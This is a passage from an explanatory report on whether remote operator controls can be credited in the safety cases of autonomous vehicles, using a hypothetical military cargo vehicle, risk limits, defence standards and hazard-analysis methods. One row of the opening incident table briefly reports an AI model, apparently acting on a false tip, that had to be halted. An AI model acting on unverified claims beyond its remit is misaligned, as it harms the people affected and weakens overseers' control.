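| Cruise, 2023 | Assess the scene remotely after a crash | The car moved before staff connected | Koopman: wait for remote guidance | Making operator control practicable |
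| Waymo school bus, January 2026 | Tell the car whether the signals are on | Diagnosis | NTSB recommendations pending | A machine check in addition to the operator |
| Waymo freeways, 2026 | Advise a car that asks for help | Probably the cue | Freeway bar until corrected | Limited deployment |
| Patriot, 2003 | Veto a wrong engagement | Diagnosis, with little independent information | More operator control, better identification | Making operator control practicable |
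| Claude false tip, 2026 | Halt the model | Cue | No live internet access in internal evaluations | Design controls |

These cases give little support to refusing every system that lacks a usable operator control. In most of them, investigators or companies found a specific change that would have helped, and several of those changes did not involve an operator. A supporter of refusal could fairly answer that the organisations found these changes only after the harm or violation, and that a duty holder who had tested the control beforehand would have rejected it.

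The table also cannot show how often operators fail, because investigators rarely examine interventions that succeed. About 19 minutes before the Tempe crash, Uber's software warned the same driver that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. That success is on record only because the crash happened on the same trip, and the Santa Monica agent's sensible response is on record because a car had hit a student.

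Suppose Waymo's agents answer 10,000 questions about school buses in a year and investigators learn of five wrong answers. If those are the only errors, the agents are right 99.95% of the time, and removing the agents would probably make the cars more dangerous. But investigators could know of the same five cases if there were 500 wrong answers and the other 495 went unnoticed, in which case the agents would be right only 95% of the time.

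Accident reports also leave out failures that cause no harm. Infrequent checks found 18 Uber operators using their phones, so there were probably others whose trips ended safely. Omitting these failures makes operators look better than they are, while omitting their successes has the opposite effect, and nobody can tell from accident reports which effect is larger.

The base could avoid both problems by recording every stop command, every request for help and every answer, and having someone check a random sample against the video. The sample would have to include times when the operator did nothing, because a mechanic who was missed but happened to step out of the way would appear nowhere else.

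## How a missing operator control should count when risk is accepted

Control room records might show that the operator stops vehicles in time far less often than assumed in the safety case. The team may then look for a better control and find no practicable one. Its natural next step would be to tell the duty holder that nothing more can be done and ask for a signature on that basis.

A team with no practicable controls left has passed the ALARP test, but that alone doesn't justify accepting the remaining risk, which may still be too high to tolerate. When an operator control turns out not to work, the risk may rise above the tolerable limit even though the ALARP argument still holds, because the operator no longer provides the risk reduction assumed in the safety case.

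### Where "reasonably practicable" comes from

The Coal Mines Act 1911 gave mine owners an absolute duty to make the roof and sides of every travelling road secure, according to CASCAIDr's *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017), a case summary from a British legal charity. An owner who breached this duty could escape civil liability only by proving that avoiding the breach was not reasonably practicable. In the 1949 Edwards case, part of a road had collapsed and killed a miner. The court compared the risk with the cost of making the dangerous section safe, which was not high. The cost of supporting all the owner's roads was not decisive, because many of the others were stable.

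HSE likewise tells its inspectors to consider controls location by location, because a measure that is too expensive to apply everywhere may be reasonably practicable where the risk is high or the cost is low. The cargo vehicle's team therefore can't reject a radio mast between the hangars on the grounds that covering the whole base would cost too much. It also can't cite a small budget, since HSE ignores a duty holder's ability to pay.

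Lord Justice Tucker added in the same case that cost should carry less weight as the risk grows. No court has turned this into numbers, but *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, a guide updated in October 2025 by ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator, repeats a suggestion by John Locke, a former head of HSE. For risks to workers, he thought a measure's cost could be up to three times its benefit before it became grossly disproportionate. For risks to the public, he suggested a factor of about two when the risk was low and about ten when it was higher.

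Edwards concerned the precautions a mine owner had to take. British regulators, including ONR, decide separately how much danger may remain once the owner has taken them all.

HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), which set out its tolerability framework, explains why there are two tests. Comparing costs and benefits does not limit the risk to any one person, so HSE combines it with a principle of equity, under which everyone has an unconditional right to a certain level of protection. If a risk is above the limit and no further control can reduce it, this principle makes it unacceptable whatever the benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons to allow it.

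Defence policy follows the same pattern. Under Ministry of Defence guidance (2019), equipment must not operate until someone has formally declared its risks both tolerable and ALARP. In the ministry's current diagram of risk levels, the fact that a risk cannot practicably be reduced further helps to justify it only if it is in the tolerable region, not above it.

### What the operator's credit is worth

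Credit is the share of risk reduction attributed to a control in a safety argument. The calculation below uses only invented figures to show how much can depend on credit.

In the trial described earlier, the scanner braked for a person the camera system had missed about once every 1,000 hours. Suppose the person would have got out of the way anyway in 99 of every 100 such cases. A dangerous demand, meaning a situation in which someone will be hurt unless a safeguard steps in, then arises at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per vehicle-hour. A safety monitor catches 90% of these demands, and the safety case credits the operator with catching 90% of the rest. Twenty vehicles run for a total of 40,000 hours a year, so the expected number of accidents is:

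10⁻⁵ × 0.1 × 0.1 × 40,000 = 0.004 a year

This is one accident every 250 years. The duty holder's limit is 0.01 a year, or 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ per vehicle-hour, so the system passes easily.

Now suppose the operator really catches only 5% of what the monitor misses:

10⁻⁵ × 0.1 × 0.95 × 40,000 = 0.038 a year

The system now fails, with nearly four times as many accidents as the limit allows. The only change is in the estimate of what the operator can do, not in the vehicles.

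| Monitor catches | Operator catches, of the rest | Accidents a year | Within the limit of 0.01? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 0.004 | Yes |
| 90% | 75% | 0.010 | Just |
| 90% | 5% | 0.038 | No |
| 90% | None | 0.040 | No |
| 97.5% | None | 0.010 | Just |

The operator would need to catch only 75% of the monitor's misses. Eleven surprise trials in a row without a failure would support that figure with 95% confidence. If the team gives the operator no credit, the monitor has to catch 97.5% of dangerous demands, which would take about 120 tests without a failure. Engineers could run those tests in a few days with dummies, whereas each operator trial has to surprise someone during an ordinary shift.

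A better monitor may be too expensive to pass the ALARP test. Suppose it costs £2 million and lasts ten years. Without help from the operator, it would prevent 0.03 accidents a year, or 0.3 over its life. If the team values preventing an accident at £1 million, the benefit is £300,000, and Locke's factor of three for workers would justify spending up to £900,000. The team could fairly argue that £2 million is grossly disproportionate, and its ALARP argument would succeed even though the fleet would still cause 0.04 accidents a year, four times the limit.

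ONR warns that a cost-benefit analysis cannot justify an intolerable risk. Above the limit, the ministry's standard requires further reduction whatever the cost, so the base would have to buy the monitor if it wanted to run the whole fleet at full speed. It could instead slow the vehicles or close part of the route. Running only 10,000 hours a year would reduce the total to 0.01, but each trip would be as dangerous as before.

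The limit has to cover all of the vehicle's hazards together. HSE expects duty holders to assess hazards as a whole, not one at a time. If fog on the bend, fuel on the road and missed pedestrians each led to 0.004 accidents a year, each would look acceptable on its own, but the total of 0.012 would exceed the limit.

A fleet can also meet its limit while exposing one person to a high risk. HSE therefore assesses risk to a hypothetical individual, such as the person most exposed. Its upper limits are a 1 in 1,000 chance of death per year for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who have a risk imposed on them. Suppose one accident in five is fatal and a mechanic at the workshop bears a tenth of the fleet's risk. At 0.01 accidents a year, the mechanic's chance of death is 1 in 5,000 a year, which is within HSE's limit for workers but twice its limit for the public.

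Even at 0.038 accidents a year, the mechanic's risk would be about 1 in 1,300, which is within HSE's limit for workers. HSE stresses that its limits are guidelines and rarely decide a case, because it derived them from the activities that are hardest to control. In construction, for example, the actual death rate in 1999/2000 was 1 in 21,438. A duty holder who adopted only HSE's outer limit could therefore approve a fleet far more dangerous to the mechanic than a building site, so the base has good reason to set a stricter limit.

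### When the operator misses what the monitor misses

Multiplying the two failure rates is valid only if the operator's rate is for the cases the monitor missed. The operator's failure rate over all cases may be quite different, because whatever makes the monitor fail may also make the operator fail.

Suppose the vehicles meet 100 dangerous demands and the monitor misses ten of them, all with low sun shining into the sensors. The operator would catch 90 of the 100 and is credited with 90%, but the low sun also washes out the operator's video. If the operator catches 88 of the 90 demands that the monitor catches and only two of the ten it misses, eight get past both safeguards. Multiplying the two miss rates predicts one. The fleet would have 0.032 accidents a year instead of the predicted 0.004, and would fail even though the 90% was accurate.

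Trust in the monitor can have the same effect as sunlight, because an operator who relies on the monitor will be slowest to respond when it does not react.

The dependence can also mean that the operator does better than an average suggests, as may happen with the fuel leak. The only way to find out is to test operators on situations that the monitor misses. Until the team has run these trials, it would be prudent to calculate the risk without the operator, and afterwards to add only as much credit as the trials support.

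### Software control categories in MIL-STD-882E

Some standards use a rating instead of a percentage. Engineers rate how far someone or something can intervene, and the rating determines how much design work they must do.

One of these is the US Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E*, the system safety standard for military programmes. It dates from 2012, and the version in force is the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), which adds Change 1. A revision F has been under discussion. According to 2024 slides published by NDIA, an American defence industry association, a working group had found 62 gaps in revision E, and the Air Force would draft a successor if the responsible bodies recommended and approved one. The Department of the Air Force's *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP* (2026), a supplement dated 1 May 2026, still cites revision E.

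Engineers first put each software function into one of five control categories. They combine the category with the severity of the worst outcome to get a software criticality index, where 1 demands the most work:

| Control category | What the software does | Index if someone could die | Index if someone could be permanently but partially disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls hardware, with no possibility of planned detection and intervention | 1 | 1 |
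| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls hardware but leaves time for independent safety mechanisms, or shows information on which an operator must act immediately | 1 | 2 |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that something or someone else must complete, or supplies critical information, with redundant independent safeguards for each hazardous condition | 2 | 3 |
| 4. Influential | Supplies information for decisions, but nobody has to act on it to avoid an accident | 3 | 4 |
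| 5. No safety impact | Has no effect on safety | 5 | 5 |

If nothing else could intervene between the hangars, the cargo vehicle's driving software would be in category 1 there. On a stretch where an independent safeguard had time to stop the vehicle, the software could be in category 2. Both categories give an index of 1 for a hazard that could kill someone, so losing the safeguard doesn't change that rating. For less severe injuries, losing it changes the index from 2 to 1.

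Nagy and Sivapragasam (2021) conclude in *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions* that completing all the tasks required for an index of 1 would probably be impossible for machine learning. An index of 1 adds analysis of the code itself to the work required for an index of 2. Engineers may have to show, for example, that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. For the rule "brake if an object is within three metres and the vehicle is moving", they would run tests that change the distance but not the movement, and the other way round. A trained network does not contain its rules in this form.

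They recommend designing the system so that the learned function falls into category 3. For the cargo vehicle, a separate controller might have to confirm each command before the motor received power, with independent safeguards as backup. A person could complete the command, but category 3 does not require this, and a stop button alone would not satisfy it. A team that claimed category 3 because an operator watches a screen would be giving in to the incentive that Nagy and Miller found in Navy certification.

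A team that cannot complete the work for an index of 1 may still be able to field the system. The programme manager must either pay for the missing tasks or record a high risk and seek formal acceptance of it.

### Controllability in ISO 26262

ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of road vehicles, was written for series-production vehicles, so it would not automatically apply to a military cargo vehicle. But *MIL-STD-882E* gives little detail on how to match safety measures to each level of risk, and *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025) describes how military programmes can use ISO 26262 to help with this.

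Under ISO 26262, engineers rate a hazardous event by how severe the injuries could be, how often the vehicle is in a situation where the event could occur, and how well people could avoid the harm. The last rating is called controllability. Together the three determine an integrity level from A to D, and D is the most demanding. For an event with the highest ratings for severity and exposure, controllability alone decides the level:

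| Class | Meaning | Share of people who could usually avoid harm | Integrity level |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Simply controllable | At least 99% | B |
| C2 | Normally controllable | 90% to 99% | C |
| C3 | Difficult to control or uncontrollable | Less than 90% | D |

Suppose a fault makes the drive computer apply power when it should not, on a stretch where soldiers are nearly always on the road. If almost any driver on board could press a separate brake in time, the event is C1 and the computer needs level B. If the manufacturer removes the driver and nobody else can prevent the harm, the event becomes C3 and the level rises to D. Engineers must then use stricter development and testing methods, and the target for random hardware failures becomes ten times tighter, at 10⁻⁸ per hour.

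Losing the driver does not always have this effect, because controllability also depends on whether other people at risk can avoid harm. If the vehicle moves at walking pace in the open, most pedestrians could step aside, and the event might stay at C2. Adding a remote operator would not lower the rating when the soldier steps into the road eight metres ahead, because hardly anyone could react in time.

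The standard is significantly limited for machine learning because it covers only hazards caused by malfunctions, and a camera system can mistake a mechanic for a crate without malfunctioning. A companion standard, ISO 21448, deals with such shortcomings but does not use integrity levels. Raising the drive computer from integrity level B to D would therefore make the computer more reliable but would not improve the camera system.

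When no operator can intervene, both standards require more from the design rather than forbidding the system, which is broadly what supporters of machine safeguards want. A duty holder can still refuse a system that meets either standard, because a high rating for engineering effort does not show that the remaining risk is tolerable.

### Who accepts the risk

In British defence, the size of a risk affects who may accept it. The Ministry of Defence uses four levels of duty holder when a regulation requires it, or when a military activity carries a credible risk to life that ordinary safety arrangements do not control well enough. It introduced the system after the 2009 Nimrod Review, an inquiry into the loss of a Royal Air Force aircraft.

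- **Executive duty holders** lead the four main areas of defence and appoint the senior duty holders.
- **Senior duty holders** are typically the chiefs of military commands. They set the level of risk that the two levels below them may hold.
- **Operating duty holders** answer to them for activities in a defined area.
- **Delivery duty holders** are usually closest to the activity, and on the base this might be the officer accountable for vehicle operations.

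Suppose the senior duty holder lets the base's officer accept up to 0.01 accidents a year. The officer can then sign if the estimate is 0.004, but has to send the decision upwards if it is 0.038. An inflated credit for the operator therefore understates the risk and leaves the decision with someone who should not be making it.

The Ministry of Defence also requires people to elevate a risk when they are uncertain whether the current controls are adequate, so the team does not have to prove that the higher figure is right before it involves a more senior officer. This requirement seems to cover an operator control that nobody has tested in realistic conditions.

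If nobody in the chain can make the risk both tolerable and ALARP, the risk goes to the Secretary of State. The activity should stop in the meantime unless ministers have endorsed an overwhelming operational need in advance. Carrying ammunition to troops under attack might qualify, but carrying spare parts across a base in peacetime would be very unlikely to.

American programmes similarly require more senior officials to accept greater risks. *MIL-STD-882E* leaves the choice of authority to Department of Defense instructions. Under these, a programme manager can accept low and medium risks, a programme executive officer must accept serious ones, and only the head of acquisition for the service or agency can accept high ones. A representative of the system's users must also agree to serious and high risks. So if engineers cannot analyse a learned component as an index of 1 requires, and the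 programme manager decides to proceed anyway, the head of acquisition must accept the risk.

### What the duty holder needs to know

The person who signs the risk acceptance may not be an engineer. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend writing requirements that a non-technical audience can understand. They also want teams to tell duty holders clearly and succinctly when doubts about a system have led to limits on what it can do. Users need to know these limits too, for example through training.

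For the cargo vehicle, the most useful information would probably fit on one page. The page would give the expected number of accidents both with the operator's credit (0.004) and without it (0.04), because an officer who sees only the 0.004 cannot tell that a tenfold difference depends on one person's attention. It would also describe the trials behind the credit, the places where no operator can help, such as the gap between the hangars, and the controls that the team rejected, with their prices.

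Equipment suppliers share this duty. According to the Ministry of Defence, they must report to the duty holder any failure to meet agreed safety criteria and agree a plan for dealing with it. For instance, if the supplier's next update lowered the monitor's detection rate from 90% to 80%, the expected number of accidents would double, and the figure the officer had signed off would no longer be correct.

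### Comparing the vehicle with a lorry and driver

So far the calculation has compared the driverless fleet with a fixed limit. The base could also compare the fleet with the lorries it would replace, and this can change the decision in either direction.

Suppose lorries with drivers would cause 0.002 accidents a year on the same deliveries, while the driverless fleet, after some improvements, would cause 0.008. The fleet's risk is tolerable because it is within the limit of 0.01, but keeping the drivers would be safer. HSE expects a duty holder to choose the option with the lowest remaining risk unless its cost is grossly disproportionate, and will not accept a less protected option just because it is significantly cheaper. The team would have to show that the drivers' wages were grossly disproportionate to the benefit of preventing 0.006 accidents a year, which may well be possible. Saying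 that a driverless vehicle has no driver to intervene would not be enough.

HSE makes an exception when the essence of a business depends on a particular design, and then asks only how to reduce the risks of that design. It expects such cases to be rare. Clearing mines might be one, because the machine is meant to keep people away from the mines, but moving boxes between a warehouse and a workshop is not.

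Suppose instead that the lorries cause 0.02 accidents a year and the driverless fleet would cause 0.015. Both exceed the limit, so being safer than the lorries does not make the fleet tolerable. But refusing it would leave the more dangerous lorries on the road. ONR faces a similar choice with ageing nuclear plants. If it judges a plant's risk intolerable, it expects the plant to stop operating unless there is no safer alternative. By the same reasoning, a base that could not suspend its deliveries might run the driverless fleet for a while and reduce the risk as quickly as it could. The American bill that would let the Secretary of Defense field some unmonitored weapons also relies on such a comparison.

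A lower accident total can still leave some people worse off. Of the lorries' 0.02 accidents, 0.012 might injure drivers and 0.008 pedestrians. A driverless fleet with 0.015 accidents would injure no drivers, but the risk to pedestrians would almost double, from 0.008 to 0.015. HSE's principle of equity implies that the duty holder should check the limit for pedestrians separately, since removing the risk to drivers does not protect pedestrians.

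The base would also struggle to find reliable accident figures for its lorries. At 0.02 accidents a year, it would expect one in 50 years, so its own records would be almost useless for estimating the rate. Army-wide records would contain more accidents, but on different roads and often at higher speeds.

### Whether autonomous systems should face a stricter limit

Bloomfield and colleagues say people might tolerate less risk from autonomous systems, which could be because of public perception or because the first deployment is small. They warn that this lower tolerance could require a level of assurance that is difficult to achieve. They leave whether people *should* tolerate less risk to wider debate.

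British policy could allow a different limit. HSE accepts that tolerability changes with circumstances and public expectations, and it noted in its 1992 guidance on nuclear power that some industries' risks are arguably more readily acceptable than others'.

Supporters of a stricter limit can point out that HSE already allows the public only a tenth of the risk it allows workers, partly because the public has the risk imposed on it. A pedestrian has no say in how a driverless vehicle behaves and has no driver to make eye contact with. The same fault can also affect many vehicles at once. HSE believes society objects more to one accident that kills ten people than to ten accidents that kill one each, although a fault shared by twenty cargo vehicles would more likely cause a series of separate accidents.

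The argument against a stricter limit is that it can lead to more injuries. If the limit for the driverless fleet were 0.001 accidents a year instead of 0.01, a monitor without operator credit would have to catch 99.75% of dangerous demands, and the team would need about 1,200 tests without a failure to show that it did. Suppose the monitor catches only 98%, which gives 0.008 accidents a year, while the existing human-driven lorries cause 0.02. The stricter limit would keep those lorries in service and cause an extra 0.012 accidents a year, and the people injured would be no better off because a human was driving.

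Much of the demand for a stricter limit may come from uncertainty about the accident rate. Nobody knows a new system's accident rate as well as a lorry's, and Bloomfield and colleagues note that it is hard to convert a learned component's test scores into a probability of failure. A team can allow for this in its estimate by using a cautious detection rate and counting operator intervention only where it has been tested. If the duty holder then applies a limit ten times stricter for the same reason, they count the uncertainty twice. A stricter limit is easier to defend when the reason is that people have not agreed to the risk. In that case, it should also apply to a lorry that soldiers cannot avoid, and the base should record the reason alongside the limit.

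## Whether a requirements review can find the gap

A duty holder can weigh the lack of an operator control only if someone has noticed it. On the cargo vehicle, the gap is easy to overlook because the hazard list has "operator stops vehicle" against almost every entry. The team's best chance to notice it before deployment is a requirements review, in which qualified people examine whether the safety requirements are well defined, complete and valid.

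### The template for a requirements review

Bloomfield and colleagues wrote a template for arguing that a system will be acceptably safe if it meets its requirements. The argument rests on three claims:

| Claim | Meaning | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Well defined | Each requirement is clear, testable and feasible, and none contradicts another | Minutes of a review by qualified people |
| Complete | The requirements cover every identified hazard and all relevant laws, standards and policies | A hazard analysis, with a matrix that traces each hazard to a requirement |
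| Valid | Meeting the requirements makes the risk tolerable and ALARP | Risk assessment, simulation, experience with similar systems, and a cost-benefit analysis of controls |

A requirement can satisfy one claim and fail another. "The operator shall press stop within two seconds of an alarm" is clear and easy to test, but not valid if the vehicle can reach someone in one second.

A missing operator control comes up under validity. Reviewers list every potential control, then judge which are practicable. For the stretch between the hangars, the list might include a radio mast, an external stop button and an attendant on foot. If the reviewers reject the mast and the attendant on cost, and conclude that nobody there could reach the button in time, they have found that no operator control is practicable on that stretch. They also have a written reason for each rejection, which they need for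 the ALARP argument. A team that listed only the controls it already planned to use would have neither this finding nor the reasons.

Bloomfield and colleagues also suggest a basic check that someone has considered controls for every identified cause. The cargo vehicle could pass this check too easily, because "Operator stops vehicle" would count as a control for low sun even if the sun also washes out the operator's video.

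The reviewers must be "suitably qualified and experienced personnel", a British defence term, and the team must show evidence of the reviewers' background and training. For the hazard analysis, Bloomfield and colleagues want end users, safety engineers and experts in autonomous systems and in the type of machine learning used. For the requirements review, they want people who know how the system will be deployed and how to test it. Neither list includes human-factors specialists, who would know how long people take to notice a problem on a screen. The base could partly make up for this by inviting someone who has worked night shifts in the control room.

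### Recording and answering a doubt

The defeaters in the template came from two workshops in 2020, one in June on requirements for autonomous systems and one in July on sensors, guards and monitors. Bloomfield and colleagues report that every defeater the experts raised on requirements fitted somewhere in the existing argument, and they take this as some assurance that the argument's structure is sound. This is fairly weak evidence, because the experts were commenting on that argument and probably thought in its terms.

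A team that uses the template draws each relevant defeater on a diagram of the safety case, with a link to the claim it challenges. The team then judges that the defeater does not apply, or tries to answer it with new evidence or further claims, which may reduce the doubt without removing it. For example, if nobody can trace "detect people" to particular lines of code, the team might run more tests, or narrow the requirement to people the camera system has been shown to detect.

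Surprise trials on the open road might resolve the defeater about the cargo vehicle's operator controls for that part of the route, but not for the stretch between the hangars. The team could close that stretch, or leave the defeater unresolved there and claim no credit for the operator.

Bloomfield and colleagues expect that a team will often simply judge that a defeater is no longer a significant source of doubt. A later reader may not be able to tell why. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard form to fix this, based on a review of 46 papers. The form records where the doubt came from, the reasoning behind it, the reviewers' expertise, the proposed remedy and the risk that remains. It also gives each defeater a status, such as open, mitigated or residual.

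One of their example cards concerns a drone that combines several sensors to avoid other aircraft. When the sensors disagree, the drone can alternate between avoiding an object and ignoring it. The card lists a remedy but also records that some airframes cannot use it and that the drone may still miss an aircraft, so the status stays open. A card for the stretch between the hangars could record just as plainly that there is no radio link and no operator control, that a mast was rejected on cost, and that a named officer accepted the risk.

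Gohar and colleagues found that several defeaters in the literature were too general to be useful, little more than "unless it doesn't work". They also warn of "defeater hacking", in which a team makes its case look robust by answering many minor doubts and leaving out the serious ones. A form cannot prevent this, and Gohar and colleagues have not yet tested their form with users.

### Remedies that depend on each other

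Bloomfield and colleagues list possible responses to each defeater. Three of their entries concern missing controls:

| What the team cannot find | Suggested responses |
|---|---|
| Practicable design controls | Add a safety monitor; add operator controls where this is still safe; consider not deploying; deploy in a limited capacity |
| Practicable operator controls | Consider not deploying; deploy in a limited capacity |
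| Feasible controls of any kind | Consider a fundamental redesign; consider whether the risk is tolerable; deploy with limits on use |

Adding operator controls can make up for missing design controls only if some operator control is practicable. On the foggy bend, the safety monitor and the operator can only stop the vehicle, which is the wrong response there. Adding operator controls therefore doesn't solve the problem, and the team should be considering a redesign.

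A reviewer could miss the gap by working through the entries one at a time. The entries on design and operator controls are in the requirements table, while the entry on having no controls at all is in the hazard analysis table. The reviewer might mark the missing design control as "covered by the operator" and, a few lines later, mark the missing operator control as "covered by limited deployment". Both marks look reasonable, but the vehicle would still take the bend with nothing to prevent a collision. Checking all the controls for each hazard together would avoid this mistake.

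### Tracing commands and feedback with STPA

The usual hazard analysis methods are not especially good at finding a missing operator control. According to *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026), many of them rely heavily on expert brainstorming or focus on failures of single components, so they are less suited to problems in how people and automation work together. For example, an operator can have too little time to stop the vehicle even though no component has failed.

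System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, looks at control instead. Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, describe its four steps, which would go roughly like this for the cargo vehicle:

1. The analysts list losses, such as an injured mechanic, and the hazards that could lead to them. They turn each hazard into a constraint: the vehicle must stop before it reaches a person.
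2. They draw who or what enforces each constraint, which commands it can give and what feedback it receives. Every constraint they intend to enforce needs at least one controller, which can be a person or a machine.
3. They ask how each command could be unsafe if it were absent, wrong, badly timed, out of sequence, too long or cut short.
4. They ask why that might happen, and change the design if necessary.

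The drawing from step 2 may already show the gap. Between the hangars, no command goes from the operator to the vehicle and no video comes back. Elsewhere the gap is more likely to appear when the analysts examine the stop command:

| Problem with the stop command | Example | Possible reason |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | The operator does not stop the vehicle for a kneeling mechanic | The operator is helping another vehicle |
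| Wrong | The operator stops the vehicle on the foggy bend | The operator assumes that stopping is always safe |
| Badly timed | The brakes take hold after the vehicle has reached the soldier | The whole chain takes longer than 0.9 seconds |
| Cut short | The operator releases the vehicle after a collision | Nobody has looked underneath it |

*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) gives four conditions that help with the last step. A controller needs a goal, a way to affect the system, a way to observe its state and a model of how it behaves. A person who controls an AI system also needs a model of how the AI behaves. The cargo operator cannot affect or observe the vehicle between the hangars. On the bend, the operator can do both but has the wrong model of what stopping will achieve. After a software update, the operator's model of the camera system may also be out of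 date.

STPA can include people directly. *Systems-theoretic Safety Assessment of Robotic Telesurgical Systems* (2015) describes control structures that extend from physical components to human operators, managers and regulators. STPA can also show what a system must do when nobody is expected to step in. *Using STPA in Compliance with ISO 26262 for Developing a Safe Architecture* (2017) analysed a fully automated car whose driver never has to take control, and identified 27 unsafe control actions. One resulting constraint is that the driving software must always give the motion controller a valid trajectory on a highway. The analysts could not rely on a driver to take over if the software failed to do so.

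The method prompts analysts to ask whether a command could come too late, but it does not give the number of seconds available, so they still have to do the stopping calculation. It also takes a lot of work. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) estimates that a small system with 5 components and 20 control actions could produce 80 unsafe control actions and 320 loss scenarios. A tired team might well copy "operator stops vehicle" into many of those scenarios.

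### Guidewords and task analysis

A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) is an older method from the process industries. A team takes each intended function and applies guidewords such as "no", "late", "part of" and "other than". For the stop command, "no" might lead the team to consider the lost radio link, "late" an operator looking at the wrong screen, and "other than" a command that stops the wrong vehicle. The method is systematic, but *Benchmarking Large Language Model Workflows for Efficient HAZOP Study Generation* (Liang and Sin, 2026) notes that it requires extensive expert discussion and manual documentation.

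In a HAZOP, the team looks for departures from what the designers intended, so the method is better at finding a weak operator control than one that nobody thought to include. If the design has no command for sending a vehicle to a lay-by, the team has no such command to test with the guide word "late". STPA has an advantage here because the team starts from the constraint and works out who can enforce it.

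An operator task analysis can fill in the times. An analyst breaks the job into steps and records what the operator has to see, decide and do at each one, preferably by watching real shifts. The analysis could show that the operator needs 2 seconds to notice a mechanic on a quiet afternoon and 5 when another vehicle is signalling for help. Designers can also use such an analysis to plan the workstation. For example, *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) cites a proposal to apply one type, core task analysis, to the remote operation of highly automated vehicles. However, a task analysis covers only the tasks the operator has been given.

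The cargo team could reasonably combine these methods. It could use a short STPA to identify where a person is supposed to act, a task analysis to check whether they can, and a HAZOP to look for ways the stop command could go wrong.

### A review of the cargo vehicle

The reviewers could then put their findings in a table with one row per hazard. The vehicle travels at 5 metres per second unless stated otherwise:

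| Hazard | Assumed operator action | Cue | Time | Authority | Test evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed mechanic between the hangars | Stop | None, no video | None, no link | Yes | None | No operator control. Rely on the scanner or close the stretch |
| Missed soldier who steps out 8 metres ahead | Stop | Soldier on one of four screens | 0.9 s available, about 3.5 s needed | Yes | None | No credit. Rely on the scanner |
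| Missed mechanic kneeling on the open road | Stop | Vehicle fails to brake at 10 metres | 1.4 s available, about 3.5 s needed | Not with fuel on board | None | No credit yet. Add a warning, slow to 3 m/s and change the fuel rule |
| Fog on the blind bend | Stop | False obstacles on the screen | Enough | Yes | None | Wrong action. Hold at the lay-by before the bend |
| Fuel across the road | Stop | Soldiers running from the tanker | Possibly minutes | Yes | None | Plausible. Run drills and add an external stop button |

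The original hazard list had the same three words in all five rows, but only the fuel leak has an operator control that might work with the vehicle as it is now. The missed mechanic on the open road could have one after three changes. The columns for cue, time and authority help most in finding the gap, because a reviewer has to imagine a particular person at a particular moment to fill them in.

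The column for test evidence shows which operator abilities have been tested. The team might believe that operators would recognise a fuel leak from the way soldiers were running, but nobody has staged a leak during an ordinary shift, so the review does not yet count this as something operators can do.

### Making the requirement testable

A draft specification for the vehicle might include the requirement "The operator shall intervene if necessary". It does not say when an intervention is necessary, what the operator should do or how quickly, so no test could show that the team had failed to meet it. After an accident, people could also easily say that the operator had violated the requirement.

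Among their example requirements, Bloomfield and colleagues include one that a system shall "provide information in sufficient time to deploy response". The evidence for it would have to cover the system's timing and the reasons for believing that the timing requirements are right. This is an improvement because it puts a duty on the system as well as on the person. It is still a high-level requirement, and the team has to work out what "sufficient" means. For the mechanic on the open road, the result might be:

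| Subject | Requirement | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | The vehicle shall not exceed 3 m/s where people walk | Speed records |
| Warning | If the monitor suspects a missed person, an alarm shall sound in the control room within 0.3 s, while the vehicle is at least 10 metres away | Timed runs towards dummies |
| Operator | An operator with four vehicles shall send the stop command within 2 s of the alarm, in at least 90% of cases | 30 surprise trials in ordinary shifts, with no failures |
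| Link and brakes | The brakes shall take hold within 0.2 s of the command | Timed stops along the whole route |
| Coverage | The vehicle shall not rely on the operator where the radio link can drop out | Radio survey |

The delays total 2.5 seconds, short enough for the vehicle to stop within 10 metres at that speed. Thirty trials without a failure would be good evidence that operators meet the 90% target.

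If the alarm is reliable, the team should connect it directly to the brakes. If it raises too many false alarms for that, the operator trials have to include false alarms at a realistic rate.

### Taking a deviation to the risk acceptance authority

A review achieves little if nobody acts on its findings. The US Department of Defense recommends that military programmes document their adherence to the safety precepts and any deviation from them, with an engineering rationale. When a programme does not apply a precept, the official with authority to accept the risk should review and approve the resulting increase in the system's risk.

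Under the rule, the cargo vehicle's stretch between the hangars would need that official's approval as a deviation from the precept that an operator can abort the mission. The rationale would describe the missing radio link, the rejected mast and the remaining scanner. This is better than marking a defeater "residual" on a diagram, because a named person has to agree to the deviation.

The qualifiers in the precepts give teams a way to avoid seeking approval. A team could argue that an abort between the hangars is not "feasible", so leaving it out is not a deviation. Following the recommendation to document adherence as well would at least produce a written claim that someone could challenge. A base that adopted the rule could close the loophole by treating every use of "not feasible" as a deviation.

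The official also needs to know how serious the gap is. Gregorian and Yoo (2021), in *A System-Theoretic Approach to Risk Analysis*, suggest using STPA to fill in the risk matrix of the American system safety standard. Because the probability of a loss is often hard to estimate, they rate the effectiveness of the mitigation instead, with levels for system design, for detection with a response, and for training and procedures. In this scheme, "operator stops vehicle" would probably count as detection with a response if there is an alarm, and otherwise only as a procedure. This would draw attention to weak operator controls, but it would not produce the yearly accident figure that the duty holder's limit requires.

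### How well reviewers agree

Studies rarely measure whether reviews like this find the gaps that matter. Bloomfield and colleagues report that a wide audience received their templates well, and planned to try them on a specific vehicle next. People can like a template that does not help them find gaps, so the good reception is not evidence that the templates work.

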